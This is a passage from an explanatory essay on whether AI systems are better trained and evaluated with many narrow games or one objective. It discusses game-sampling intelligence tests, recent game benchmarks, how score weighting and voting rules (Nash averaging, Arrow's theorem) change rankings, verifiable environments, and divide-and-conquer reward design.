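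Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, respond by opening the system to people. Players swap roles, the rules change over time, and a single game can reward several things at once, such as accuracy, originality and ethical conduct. They imagine people and AI systems around the world playing these games and constantly producing new material. People would also bring the outside judgement that a closed system lacks. But a game that rewards both accuracy and originality needs a way to trade one against the other, so its score loses some of the simplicity that made narrow games attractive. Wen and colleagues include a table that rates language games above older training methods, but they assigned the ratings themselves.

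### Sampling games to measure intelligence

Schaul had worked on a many-games approach 13 years earlier, to test agents rather than train them. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber observed that researchers had once expected progress in chess to yield methods for real-world problems, but that it had not. They wanted to test agents on a broad selection of unfamiliar games.

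They started from Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the weighted sum over all computable environments that nobody can calculate. Their version replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that a computer can find:

K(*m*) = *l*(*m*) + log τ(*m*)

- *l*(*m*) is the length of the game's description, which does not have to be the shortest possible one.
- τ(*m*) is the time a computer is expected to need to run one round of the game.

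A game with a 20-bit description and a running time of 1,024 units has a complexity of 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30. Doubling the running time adds 1, the same as one more bit of description. If the game has a fixed opponent, the opponent's program counts as part of the description, so a game against a strong chess computer is more complex than the same game against a weak one.

The test then draws games at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K(*m*)), and averages the agent's results:

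Estimated Υ(π) = (1/*N*) × Σ V(π, *m*), summed over the *N* games drawn.

As in Legg and Veness's test, games with more weight are sampled more often, so their scores need no further weighting. The tester can stop at any time, and a larger sample gives a more accurate estimate.

Each agent gets a fixed amount of time for a game and divides it into a learning phase and an evaluation phase. Only the evaluation phase counts, so an agent can experiment at first without lowering its score. The agent chooses when to switch, which makes it possible to compare a program that reasons from the start with one that needs thousands of practice rounds.

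Legg and Veness's random programs often produced dull or incomprehensible environments. Schaul and colleagues proposed sampling from a *game description language* instead. This is a notation for writing games, with an interpreter that makes each valid description playable. Every game it describes has moves, observations and a score, which an arbitrary program usually lacks.

The language used to describe the games also biases which skills the test rewards, as Legg and Veness's choice of programming language does. A language with a term for a square board but none for a contract would rarely produce anything like the firm's supplier game. The paper compares three existing languages. One from Stanford University can describe many games but favours board games, and it needs two pages to describe noughts and crosses. Ludi, a more specialised language for board games, needs six lines. The third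 can describe only games that resemble Pac-Man. Schaul and colleagues want a language that can express a wide variety of games, keeps descriptions short and produces few trivial or impossible games. They acknowledge that these aims partly conflict.

They were less worried about worthless games. Every agent will fail an impossible game, and any agent of minimal intelligence will learn a trivial one, so the agents' ranking depends on the games in between. This argument works well for a test but less well for training, where trivial games waste time and an agent may learn bad habits from a faulty one. The meta-critic in Schaul's later paper judges which games should be played, which the earlier test didn't need.

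### Tests built from human games

In the more recent *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose letting human taste determine which games matter. They define human games as those people design for people to play. They would like to sample from all the games people could invent and enjoy, with more weight on those people are likely to create and share. They argue that cultures use games as miniatures of real activities to prepare their members for the world, so a player who could learn any human game would have most of the abilities that human life requires. They contrast this distribution with universal ones such as Legg and Hutter's, which consist mostly of games nobody would build or enjoy.

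The researchers first collected 7,500 entries from the Apple App Store charts of 15 countries and 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept popular, highly rated games that players could try within a few minutes and without much specialist knowledge. A language model rewrote 100 of them as simple browser games, and people played these and requested corrections until the games worked. Each game took about half an hour to produce.

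Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played all 100. The models were too slow for real-time play, so the software paused each game every second to collect their next key presses. The researchers set the median human score in each game to 100 and combined the results with a *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 8.26, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 7.74 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 7.49. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. The models did little better on games that required no quick timing, so slow reactions do not explain the gap between them and people.

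The overall figures are geometric means, which very low scores pull down sharply, and the researchers raised every score below 1 to 1 before combining them. A model that matched the median player in half the games and scored nothing in the rest would get 10, although its ordinary average would be 50. The actual results were also split, with almost nothing in 30% to 40% of the games and typically 10% to 30% of the human level in most of the others. The models came closest to human players in games that mainly required one ability, and did much worse when a game required several at once.

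The 100 games also sample human abilities unevenly. Three members of the research team rated how much each game relied on each of seven abilities. Timing and coordination was the main demand in 39 games and visual processing in 17. Planning was the main demand in four, social reasoning in one and memory in none. No game lasted longer than two minutes. Ying and colleagues report these gaps and plan to add longer and more social games. A further problem for the firm is that a sample of popular games will tend to omit the dull work a useful assistant has to do, such as reconciling invoices.

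The low scores may already be out of date. The researchers also ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the Claude Code software on the ten public games. It scored 12.46, compared with 5.91 for Opus 4.5 in the standard setup. Both the model and the software changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of puzzle games that its own studio designed to be unlike existing ones. The games contain no words or instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and the rules. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked at whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people needed, and later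 levels count for more, according to *Schema* (2026). The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 that developers cannot freely download.

In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize does not take this as proof of general intelligence, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

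The format of the games matters as well. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. The visual grids may therefore have contributed a good deal to the low scores in March, much as the description language would have affected results in the 2011 test.

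A test of this kind also becomes less informative once developers train on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this can happen with the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, which were grid puzzles with checkable answers. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, verify the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes Game Arena, where models compete against one another at games such as chess, so the test gets harder as the opponents improve.

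## The objection that weighting the games restores a single objective

Under Schaul's proposal, the firm has several trustworthy scores but must still decide how often to play each game. On the third position, that decision amounts to writing a single objective after all, because the schedule gives each game a weight and the weights determine which system is judged better. No formula can choose good weights without a judgement about what matters, and designers who try to avoid weights by using only rankings risk contradictory or unstable results. The argument draws on the theory of training, the design of benchmarks and the study of voting, but none of its sources makes the whole argument.

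### A fixed schedule is a weighted sum

Suppose the scheduler gives each game a fixed share of the rounds. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of game *i*, let θ stand for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and let *J*ᵢ(θ) be the model's average score in game *i*. Each round changes θ slightly in the direction that raises the score of the current game fastest. This direction is the *gradient* of the score, written ∇*J*ᵢ(θ). Since game *i* supplies a fraction *p*ᵢ of the rounds, the average update is

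*p*₁∇*J*₁(θ) + … + *p*ₙ∇*J*ₙ(θ) = ∇[*p*₁*J*₁(θ) + … + *p*ₙ*J*ₙ(θ)].

The two sides are equal because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and a constant factor can move inside the gradient. The right-hand side is the gradient of one number, so the fixed schedule is a single objective with the shares as its weights. If the assistant spends 70% of its rounds on invoices and 30% on supplier negotiations, training pushes it on average in the same direction as a single score of 0.7 × invoices + 0.3 × negotiation would. The schedule can therefore miss a good compromise whatever the weights, a weakness Vamplew and colleagues found in weighted sums.

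A game's weight depends on its scoring scale as well as its share of training. If the firm marks negotiation out of 500 and invoices out of 100, the gradient for negotiation is five times as large as it would be if both were marked out of 100. This has the same effect on the average update as playing the negotiation game five times as often. A training program that rescales the scores changes the weights again. A game that nobody thought of has a weight of zero. A firm therefore sets weights through its choice of games, its timetable and its units, even if it has never discussed them.

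The equation describes the average of many small updates from the same starting point, and long blocks of practice on one game can behave differently. It also assumes that the shares stay fixed. Shares that change with the learner need not correspond to any fixed objective. Suppose the scheduler trains the assistant on invoices until its invoice score reaches 80, then on negotiation until its negotiation score reaches 50, and keeps alternating. The assistant starts at 60 for invoices and 50 for negotiation. Invoice practice raises its invoice score to 80 but makes it curt, which lowers its negotiation score to 40. Negotiation practice then returns it to exactly its starting state. If every update raised some fixed objective, that objective would be higher at the end of the loop than at the start, which is impossible because the assistant is the same at both points.

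Other adaptive schedules do have a single objective. A scheduler that plays each game in proportion to the points still missing from a maximum of 100 pushes the assistant in the direction that raises the sum of 100*J*ᵢ − *J*ᵢ²/2 over the games. Under this objective, each further point in a game counts for less as the assistant's score in that game rises. Adaptive schedules can therefore avoid reducing to a single objective, but not all of them do, and someone still has to choose the rule the schedule follows.

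The same difficulty affects the test for keeping a game. Schaul wants to keep games that make a net-positive contribution, but when a game brings both gains and losses, the firm must decide how much each counts before it can calculate the net. In the earlier example, the firm counted how many of 50 validation tasks the assistant passed, which is a single score that weights every task equally. If 30 of those tasks involve bookkeeping and two involve suppliers, the supplier game will probably look useless, even if it teaches negotiation well.

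### How weights choose the winner

The choice of weights can change which system ranks higher. If system A scores 60 in the first game and 10 in the second, and system B scores 50 and 15, then A ranks higher when the games have equal weight, but B ranks higher when the second game has three times the weight of the first.

| How the firm combines the scores | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
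| Plain average | 35 | 32.5 | A |
| Average after multiplying the second game's scores by five | 55 | 62.5 | B |
| Average with the second game included three times | 22.5 | 23.75 | B |
| Geometric mean | 24.5 | 27.4 | B |

Neither system has changed between the rows. The two tie when the second game counts twice as much as the first, and B wins when the second game counts for more than that. The geometric mean removes the problem of units, because multiplying both systems' scores in one game by five raises their results by the same factor. Copies of a game can still change the ranking. If the firm includes the first game three times, A leads again, by 38.3 to 37.0.

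An *aggregation rule* is a method for turning scores on many games into one number or one ranking. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compared several such rules on GLUE, a benchmark that combines nine language datasets with a diagnostic test. Every rule chose the same winner among 30 entries, but the human baseline, one of those entries, rose by up to 13 places when another rule replaced the arithmetic mean. Two of the rules put humans second, because people had the best result on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor, three of the voting rules chose a different winner from the mean. These leaderboards are old, but newer models will not remove this sensitivity to the choice of rule, because it comes from the arithmetic.

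The same choice arises in *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark of 94 office tasks collected from seven companies that use AI agents in their business. The tasks include screening CVs, choosing components at the lowest cost and working out the visit dates of a clinical trial. Lu, Xu and colleagues sorted them into six occupational domains and tested 14 combinations of a language model and a commercial agent product, the software the model uses to read files and carry out its work. The overall score averages the task scores within each domain, then averages the six results.

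This gives the domains equal weight, which Lu and colleagues chose on the principle that an agent ready for production should be competent in all of them. Tasks then have unequal weights. Each of the 11 human resources tasks contributes 1/6 × 1/11, or about 1.5% of the total, while each of the 23 procurement tasks contributes about 0.7%. Splitting procurement into two domains, making seven in all, would have raised the combined weight of its tasks from 1/6 to 2/7, or from about 17% to 29%.

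Lu and colleagues also estimated the cost of having people do each task, which provides a third set of weights. The 11 software engineering tasks' share of the total weight varies greatly with the method.

| Basis of the weights | Software engineering's share of the total |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 12% |
| Equal domains | 17% |
| Hours of professional work | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, beat Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, by 53.45 to 50.78 on the average of the domains. But Gemini delivered work of higher estimated value, $89,000–133,000 against $86,000–129,000, because it did better in finance and software, where human labour costs more. GPT-5.2 in Codex overtook GLM-5 in Claude Code on value in the same way. The gaps are small, and three runs of the best combination had a standard deviation of 1.83 points, so chance may explain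 some of the order. Money doesn't provide neutral weights either, because the dollar values depend on estimated hours of labour. A language model first estimated 2,458 hours for software engineering, which would have made software dominate the whole benchmark, and an expert then cut the figure to 946.

### Choosing weights by playing a game

If the weights people choose are arbitrary, the results might supply better ones. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed *Nash averaging*, which derives the weights from a contest between two imaginary players. One picks a mix of systems to make the score high, and the other picks a mix of tasks to make it low. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. The task mix at equilibrium gives the weights, and each system's rating is its average score under them. If there are several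 equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

For systems A and B, the method first rescales each game so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1, which gives A scores of 1 and 0 and B scores of 0 and 1. The task player puts half the weight on each game, because any other mix would let the opponent choose the system that is good at the favoured game. Both systems therefore get 0.5. If the firm includes the second game three times, the three copies share that game's half of the weight and the systems still tie. With a plain average of the rescaled scores, the extra copies would have put B ahead by 0.75 to 0.25.

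The protection also applies to contests between systems, such as the supplier game. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A, so no system is best. If somebody enters a second copy of C, a plain average makes B look best, because B now has two opponents it can beat. Nash averaging divides C's weight between the copies and still rates all the systems equally. Developers can therefore add tasks and opponents without worrying that duplicates will bias the result.

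Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores on 54 Atari video games. The 20 players included learning programs, a human, and a baseline that pressed buttons at random. Learning programs had appeared to surpass people on the plain average, but the human tied with the best of them under Nash averaging. This suggested that the collection had too many games that suited current programs and too few that required specifically human skills.

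The method's inventors acknowledge several drawbacks. Its weights depend on which systems take part, so it cannot detect differences between tasks that don't affect those systems' results. It takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights. Small changes in the data can change the equilibrium abruptly. The inventors also warn that its adversarial choice of tasks may not suit automated curricula, which is a serious limitation if the firm wants weights for a training schedule.

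*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) found that these drawbacks were substantial in practice. When comparing eight learning programs, Nash averaging gave weight to only four of 54 Atari games. After a human and a random player were added, it again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was among the original four. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds of task, GPT-4 came first on seven of the eight. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on the exception, online shopping, and the rest on household tasks, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

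The method can even give last place to a system that wins most comparisons. Suppose the firm tests three assistants and rescales each game's scores to run from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Invoices | Travel | Negotiation | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 | 30.8 |
| Q | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 69.2 |

P beats each of the others in two games out of three, but it comes last because the equilibrium puts about 69% of the weight on negotiation and 15% on each of the other games. The scores cannot show whether this ranking is a mistake. The invoice and travel columns are identical, so the method treats them as copies of one game. If both measure the same care with figures, P has one strength and one complete failure, and its low rating is reasonable. If the firm needs both its accounts and its travel done well, the method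 wrongly counts P's two strengths as one. Lanctot and colleagues object to the method partly because a designer cannot make a kind of task count for more by including more tasks of that kind.

### Copies that are not quite copies

Few games are exact copies. The firm may have one game with invoices in euros and another in dollars. An assistant will score slightly differently in each, and a rule that protects only against exact copies then guarantees nothing. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the protection to near-copies. The designer first decides how far apart any two tasks are, and a formula then makes tasks that are close together share weight.

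They require several things of the formula:

- Every task has some weight, unlike in Nash averaging.
- Tasks in symmetrical positions have equal weights, and tasks that are very close have nearly equal weights.
- A slight change in the tasks changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of a task leaves the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged.

For tasks that can be represented as points in ordinary geometric space, suitable formulas provably exist and can be constructed by a known method.

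A stricter requirement, that the total weight of each cluster of near-copies stay almost unchanged however many tasks it contains, is natural but too strong. Suppose the firm has a negotiation game far from everything else and three invoice games close together. Negotiation should get about half the weight. If the three invoice games are equally far from one another, each should get a third of the other half, or 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as near-copies within the cluster, so they should get 1/8 each and the third should get 1/4. When the whole cluster is very tight, these two arrangements are almost indistinguishable, yet the strict requirement gives them considerably different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop it and require only that a new copy not affect the weights of distant tasks.

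This work deals well with a real problem, but it does not remove the need for judgement. Berriaud and Wattenhofer assume that the designer supplies the distances, and point to research on measuring them. Two invoice games may look alike even though only one tests whether the assistant notices fraud. More fundamentally, the formula corrects for repetition but does not account for importance. Four games that are equally far apart receive equal weights, even if one concerns payroll and another the choice of a newsletter's cover picture.

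### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

The firm could try to avoid weights by ignoring the size of the scores. Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the systems from best to worst, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. The firm then doesn't have to compare points in an invoice game with points in a negotiation game. But each game still has one vote, so entering a game three times gives it three votes. Rankings also discard the margin of victory, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

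Voting can also produce contradictions. Suppose three games rank three assistants as follows.

| Game | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | A | B | C |
| Travel | B | C | A |
| Negotiation | C | A | B |

A beats B in two games, B beats C in two games, and C beats A in two games. Majority rule therefore gives the firm no best assistant, even though each game's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

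Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. With games as the voters, his theorem says that if there are at least two games and three systems, no rule based on rankings can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- *Universal domain and social ordering*: whatever rankings the games produce, the rule turns them into one complete and consistent ranking.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every game ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
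- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each game ranks A against B, and never on where a third system stands.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single game determines the overall order of every pair, whatever the other games show.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both kinds of problem in real data. They used results from HELM, an evaluation project that recorded the accuracy, speed and answer length of 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. The voters here are performance measures rather than games, but the mathematics is the same. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Searching through sets of three measures, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

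Ranking the models by their average position avoids cycles but violates independence. In high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every model already in the table. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude by one place on speed and put it below GPT-3.5 overall. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects. A firm that chose its assistant this way could change its choice between two assistants because a third, less accurate one was added to the comparison.

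Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings, so it doesn't cover an average of scores, which also uses the size of the differences. When Rofin and colleagues built up the GLUE leaderboard by adding systems in random order, a new system never changed the order of two existing ones under the arithmetic mean. Under the Borda count, which awards points for position, this happened about eight times per run on average. But an average needs scores in comparable units, and choosing those units means choosing weights. The theorem therefore supports the objection, because it rules out the most obvious way to avoid weights, which is to combine rankings instead of scores.

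Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to study benchmarks with many tasks and, as Gordienko and colleagues report, found a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the games rank the systems alike, the overall order is very stable, but one game would have been enough. Games that test different things are more useful, but they give the systems more chances to change places in the overall order. The trade-off is awkward for Schaul's proposal, which relies on varied games to cover a broad aim.

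Arrow's first condition is very demanding, though, because it requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns under which simple majority voting gives a consistent ranking. The easiest to picture is *single-peakedness*. Suppose the firm can line up its assistants from the quickest to the most thorough, and each game has a best point on that line and ranks assistants lower the further they are from it. Then, of any three assistants, no game ranks the one in the middle of the line last, which rules out cycles. (In the table of three games above, every assistant comes last once, so no such line exists.) The second pattern, *group separability*, requires that any set of assistants can be split into two groups so that each game ranks one whole group above the other. The third limits the distance between the rankings.

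These patterns are common but far from universal. In the HELM data, single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or about 41%. A firm can check its own results for these patterns before it trusts a majority ranking. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, because the firm may have given payroll and newsletter pictures equal votes.

### How exact the weights must be

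Defenders of many games can accept nearly all of this and still deny that it defeats the proposal. They can reply, first, that rough weights are often good enough. If one system beats another in every game, it wins under any positive weights. When different games favor different systems, the firm may need only a bound on the games' relative weights. To choose between the system that scored 60 and 10 and the one that scored 50 and 15, it only has to decide whether the second game matters more than twice as much as the first.

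The benchmarks give this reply some support. Weighting AlphaEval's tasks equally, instead of its domains, leaves the order of all 14 combinations unchanged, even though some tasks' weights fall by a third and others rise by nearly half. Lanctot and colleagues compared nine voting rules on the Atari results, and all nine ranked Rainbow first. Only one of the eight programs changed its position relative to the others. However, the other seven were all variants of one algorithm, and the program that moved was not. Different weightings and voting rules may therefore agree most easily when the systems are similar, which is when the firm has least to decide.

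In training, too, weights matter only where games conflict. If one assistant's habits earn the highest possible score in both the invoice game and the travel game, that assistant is best under every positive weighting, and the weights affect only how fast training gets there. Weights matter much more where one game rewards haste and another rewards patience. A firm can look for such conflicts by training on one game and watching the scores in the others. It can sometimes avoid a trade-off by using more than one system. Lu and colleagues suggest sending financial research to one agent and procurement to another, which requires a comparison within each domain but no overall ranking.

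The second reply is that a designer has less to get right with a weighted sum than with a universal score. A weighted sum of four games is a single objective but not a universal score, and it requires only four weights and four scoring functions. The two have the same algebraic form, but that doesn't settle which is easier to write. Weighting still leaves gaps between the games, however, and no adjustment of the weights will determine what the assistant should do about the salary file.

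People can also inspect an explicit list of weights. A sales manager who sees that negotiation gets 10% of the rounds can argue for 30%, and the firm can work out which assistant it would then prefer. A reward model may underweight negotiation just as much, but a manager can't see this in its millions of internal numbers. Because Lu and colleagues published the scores for each domain, a company that does mostly procurement can replace their equal weights with its own. In procurement, Opus 4.6 scores 88.09 in Cursor or GitHub Copilot and 83.35 in Claude Code, even though Claude Code leads the overall table.

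Inspection is only useful if the list includes everything that acts as a weight. A timetable that gives four games 25% each still weights one game five times as heavily as the others if its scale is five times as long, and it counts bookkeeping twice if two of the games are ledgers in different currencies. The firm would have to publish the games' scales and overlaps along with their shares of the timetable.

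## Whether narrow scores are easier to get right

Four weights and four scoring functions are easier to get right than one universal score only if each scoring function is itself fairly easy to write. Schaul assumes this is true for narrow tasks. A good theoretical reason and an experiment with human designers support this assumption, but recent audits of narrow tests have found a great many errors.

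### Checking and solving

In theory, narrow scores are easier to get right because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A player may have to try many numbers and backtrack to solve a Sudoku puzzle, but a program can check the finished grid just by confirming that every row, column and box contains each number once and that the printed numbers are unchanged. The program doesn't need to know the solution, and it accepts any valid one if the puzzle has several.

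*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) relies on this gap in its 400 *verifiable environments*, each a program that generates one kind of problem and checks the answers. One environment asks for integrals, which can be very hard to find, but differentiation is routine, so the program works backwards. It might start with *x*² sin *x*, differentiate it to get 2*x* sin *x* + *x*² cos *x*, and ask the model for a function with that derivative. It can check the reply by comparing it with the original function or by differentiating it, so it never has to integrate anything.

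Checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. Another environment gives the model a map of one-way connections and asks for a route that visits every point exactly once. With 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and nobody knows a method that finds such a route quickly on every map. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming that it includes each of the 20 points once and that its 19 connections are on the map.

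The checker may also use tools that the player is not allowed to use. If the task is to sort a list of numbers, the model has to do it by reasoning, while the environment runs a sorting program. Zeng and colleagues adapted many of their environments from programming competitions in this way. They compare making the model reason to teaching a child to multiply by hand even though a calculator would be quicker. The firm's practice ledgers give its invoice game a similar advantage.

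A small change in the question can make an answer much harder to check. A program can confirm that a trip costs less than £500 by adding up the prices, but to confirm that it is the cheapest possible trip, it would have to rule out every cheaper one. It can also check a route through all 20 points far more easily than a claim that no such route exists. *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes the same limit in research mathematics, where a computer can often verify only one side of a statement. A firm that builds only games with easy checks will therefore end up with many that require an acceptable answer and few that require the best one.

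A scoring rule is easy to apply when answers are easier to check than to find, but even a perfect checker depends on somebody stating the problem correctly. For a set of 68 mathematical problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, the proof-checking language from Schaul's Riemann example. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question the mathematicians meant. An AI system wrote 18 of the statements, and Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors despite passing an initial review. The firm's travel checker has the same weakness, since it still approves the 5 a.m. departure.

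### Writing one reward at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested whether people write better rewards when they work on one environment at a time. They were responding to a common frustration in robotics, that a change that corrects a robot's behaviour in one setting often breaks it in another. They compared joint design, in which a person writes a single reward that has to work in all the training environments, with separate design, in which the person writes a reward for each environment without worrying about the others.

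In the first study, 30 people recruited online designed rewards for a robot crossing a grid with several kinds of terrain. They set the value of each terrain with a slider. Everyone worked on the same five grids both ways, and no grid contained every terrain. In the second study, 60 people designed rewards for a simulated robot arm moving near a table, a vase and a person. They used four sliders to set how much weight to give the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

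To judge the results, the researchers needed to know the right answer. They chose a true reward, kept it hidden, and showed participants the path that a robot following it would take. The participants had to find slider settings that produced the same path. The researchers then tested the designed rewards in new environments, 100 random grids in the first study, and measured their *regret*:

regret = true reward of the best possible path − true reward of the path the robot takes under the designed reward.

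If the best path across a new grid is worth 20 points and the robot takes one worth 14, the regret is 6. Regret doesn't depend directly on the slider settings, so a designed reward can look quite unlike the true one and still have no regret if it leads the robot along a path as good as the best one.

Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and produced 69.8% less regret. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Practice does not explain the result, because everyone in the grid study used separate design first, which if anything favoured joint design, and the researchers balanced the order in the arm study.

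A second possible explanation was that the statistical method Ratner and colleagues used to combine the separate rewards had improved them after the participants finished. To test this, the researchers applied a version of the same method to the jointly designed rewards. These improved, but their regret was still significantly higher than that of the separate rewards.

The advantage was smaller in follow-up studies on grids, where separate design took 25.7% less time and gave 43.6% less regret on average. It also depended on how the researchers divided the problem.

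| What the researchers varied | Clearest advantage for separate design | Little or no clear advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Terrains in each grid, out of five | Three or four | Two or five |
| Number of grids | Five | Three, seven or nine, for time taken |
| Slider settings that produce the target path in a grid | Many | Few, for regret |

When every grid contained all five terrains, the designer had to get all five sliders right each time, so working on one grid was no simpler. When each grid had only two, the trade-offs were easy under either method. The number of grids similarly affected time, because three grids are manageable together and nine separate rewards take a long time to write. Separate design still had lower regret and was easier to use across the different numbers of grids.

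These results suggest that dividing a problem helps when the parts are simpler than the whole. Reconciling invoices is much simpler than being useful, so the firm should gain from scoring it separately. Scoring a supplier negotiation separately is less promising because the negotiation involves price, timing, honesty and goodwill all at once, rather like a grid with all five terrains.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers showed participants the target behaviour, because people might otherwise have disagreed about what a good path was. They acknowledge that real designers must work out the desired behaviour themselves. The studies therefore measured how well people translate a known behaviour into numbers. The firm can easily produce a correctly reconciled ledger for its designers to work from, but it has no agreed example of a perfect negotiation. The rewards were also very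 simple, with four or five weights each, and no participant had to write a rubric for something like a letter.

### Merging the separate rewards

Ratner and colleagues merged the separate rewards into a common one because their robot would have to act in new environments for which nobody had written a reward. To merge them, they treated each reward as evidence about the true reward.

Suppose a robot has to cross two yards. It loses 1 point for each square of grass it crosses, and the designer must choose the penalty for a square of mud. In the first yard, the robot can cross one square of mud or go around it over three squares of grass. The designer wants it to go around and sets the penalty at 8. In the second yard, the way around is six squares long. The designer wants the robot to go through the mud and sets the penalty at 2.

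Neither of the two penalties for mud works in both yards. With a penalty of 8, the robot would take the long way around in the second yard, and with a penalty of 2, it would go through the mud in the first. But a single penalty can produce the right behaviour in both. Going around in the first yard is right if the penalty is more than 3, and going through the mud in the second is right if it is less than 6, so a penalty of 4 works in both yards.

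Ratner and colleagues find such a compromise by *Bayesian inference*, which adjusts the probability of each possible true reward according to how well it explains the evidence. Let θ be a candidate for the true reward and *r*ᵢ the reward the designer wrote for environment *i*. Then

P(θ | *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(*r*₁ | θ) × … × P(*r*ₙ | θ).

P(θ) is the candidate's initial probability. The method assumes that designers usually choose rewards that lead to good behaviour but sometimes make mistakes, so P(*r*ᵢ | θ) is proportional to exp(β × *R*ᵢ). *R*ᵢ is the value, measured by θ, of the path that *r*ᵢ produces in environment *i*, and β sets how reliable the designer is assumed to be.

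For the two yards, suppose the penalty for mud is 2, 4 or 8, each equally likely at the start, and β is 1.

| Possible true cost of mud | Chance that the designer sets 8 in the first yard | Chance that the designer sets 2 in the second yard | Probability after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 55.6% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 14.9% |

The robot then plans with the average of the possible rewards, weighted by these probabilities. Here the average penalty for mud is 4.0, which gives the right behaviour in both yards, although the designer never chose that number.

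The study therefore gives Schaul only partial support. It is good evidence that people write narrow scores faster and more accurately, but it used those scores to produce a common one. A firm that wants a single score could do the same by asking designers to work on one task at a time and then merging the results. The method assumes that one true reward lies behind all the environments, which was always the case in the experiments because the researchers had chosen that reward.

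### Tasks with no common reward

A common reward may not exist outside an experiment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that each of several environments can have its own reward that expresses a task, even though no single reward expresses that task in all of them. The proof uses two environments in which the same actions have opposite effects.

In an office version, two branches of a firm might use different accounting software. A ledger is either locked or unlocked, and the screen has a left and a right button. Staff in both branches press left if the ledger is unlocked and right if it is locked. The firm wants its assistant to learn this routine from a reward that depends only on whether the ledger is locked.

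| | London | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Left button | Leaves the ledger as it is | Locks or unlocks it |
| Right button | Locks or unlocks it | Leaves the ledger as it is |
| Where the routine leads | The ledger stays unlocked for new entries | The ledger stays locked for the auditors |
| A reward that teaches the routine | +1 for unlocked, −1 for locked | −1 for unlocked, +1 for locked |

Each branch has a reward that works, but no common reward can work for all of them, because it would have to make an unlocked ledger worth more than a locked one for London and less for Leeds.

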